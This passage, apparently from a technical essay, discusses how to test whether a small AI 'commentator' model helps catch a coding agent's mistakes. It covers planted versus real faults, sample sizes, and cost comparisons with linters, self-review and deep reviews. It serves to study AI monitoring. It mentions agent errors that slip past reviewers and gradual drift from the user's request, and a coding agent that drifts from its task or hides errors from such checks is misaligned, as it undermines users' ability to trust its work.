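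Vasudev and colleagues suggest a 50-task pilot to decide whether a critic is likely to help. The pilot for their household simulation correctly predicted the small benefit, but the agent succeeded so rarely that the estimate of how often the critic turns a success into a failure came from very few cases. Fifty tasks are enough to detect a 26-point fall in the success rate, but too few to show whether a commentator lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 10% to 8%.

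### How far planted faults represent real ones

Planting a fault in every session reduces the number of sessions an experiment needs. Many tests of reviewers rely on planted faults, including one in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, where both ChatGPT and a version trained as a critic caught substantially more inserted bugs than human contractors did. But a commentator that catches planted faults may not catch the ones an agent makes by itself.

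Planted faults may not represent real ones well. A planted fault often sits in otherwise sound code, while a real one may follow from a misunderstanding that also shaped the tests and the agent's summary. If researchers change the code after the turn, the digest may contain a contradiction that reveals the fault. They should therefore alter the agent's edit before the program builds the digest, and check that the rest of the record is consistent with the altered edit. Some failures, such as a gradual drift from the user's request, are almost impossible to plant convincingly.

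The origin of a fault seems to matter. When Trębacz and colleagues gave OpenAI's reviewer less time to think, it missed more known issues in both human-written and AI-written code, but the decline was steeper for AI-written code. They used real issues and a large model, so this isn't a direct test of planted faults. Still, it suggests that testing with human-written faults could make a quick, cheap reviewer of an agent's code look better than it is.

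The choice of faults can also decide the result. A researcher who planted only faults like the refund defect described earlier, which most people fixed, would find that people hardly need a commentator, while one who planted only faults like the timetable defect might conclude that a commentator is essential.

The best source of test mistakes is probably the agent's own history. A team can search later bug fixes for mistakes that its agent made and everybody missed at the time, then put them back into copies of the original sessions. The mistakes and their context are real, but the collection will still lack the best-hidden ones, because it can only include mistakes that someone eventually found. The team should also record how common each kind of mistake is, so that a rare, obvious one doesn't count as much as a frequent, subtle one.

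Even then, the absolute numbers won't transfer to natural errors. If remarks reduce the share of planted faults that survive from 60% to 45%, they may not remove a quarter of all natural errors. An experiment with planted faults is more useful for ruling out a bad commentator, because one that can't reduce the survival of known, fairly visible faults is unlikely to do better with other faults. A commentator that passes is worth testing on the 3,200 ordinary sessions per group.

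### What else the same money would buy

A commentator may improve outcomes and still be a poor use of money and attention, so the experiment should compare it with other checks that use about as much of both.

The cheapest alternatives to a commentator are a test run and a linter, a program that looks for known kinds of mistake without running the code. Most teams already have both, so every group in the experiment should have them too. Trębacz argues that an AI reviewer should add to such tools rather than repeat them. If the commentator no longer helps once every turn ends with a test run, the team needs only the test run.

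The agent can also review its own work. At the prices given at the start, Opus costs 60 times as much per token as Haiku, so a hundred Haiku remarks cost about the same as one or two Opus remarks of the same length. A fair comparison would give one group all the small commentator's remarks and have the Opus agent in the other group make one or two brief checks, perhaps just before it reports that the work is finished. İşcan's results suggest also including a fresh attempt, at least for tasks short enough to repeat.

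It is harder to compare the small commentator with a deep final review by a large model at equal cost. Anthropic's Code Review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25, which would cover the commentator's model fees for well over a year, even for a busy user.

The commentator and the deep review are closer in cost once we count the user's time. In the earlier example, a commentator raised 13 flags in 200 turns, and checking them took 26 minutes. At $60 an hour, that is $26, slightly more than the deep review, although the user has to check the review's findings too. A commentator whose remarks go only to the agent avoids most of this cost, but the agent may then use tokens on false alarms.

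Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of a single finding, which works for remarks as well:

chance it is correct × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × damage from a false alarm.

If a quarter of the remarks are correct, each correct one saves an hour, and every remark takes two minutes to check, the average remark saves 13 minutes before subtracting other time lost to false alarms. Remarks still save time overall unless the average false alarm wastes more than about 17 minutes beyond the checking, for example because the agent rewrites code that was fine. The hour saved is the least certain of these numbers because it should include only time saved on errors that nobody would otherwise have caught. The sessions with withheld remarks provide a way to estimate it.

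The experiment should measure both the number of faults left at the end and how long each group takes to reach a result that passes the hidden tests, including repairs after the deep review. The fault count alone would miss any benefit of correcting mistakes early. A remark might lead the agent to correct a mistake two turns after making it, whereas a deep review finds the mistake after the agent has finished, when other code may depend on it.
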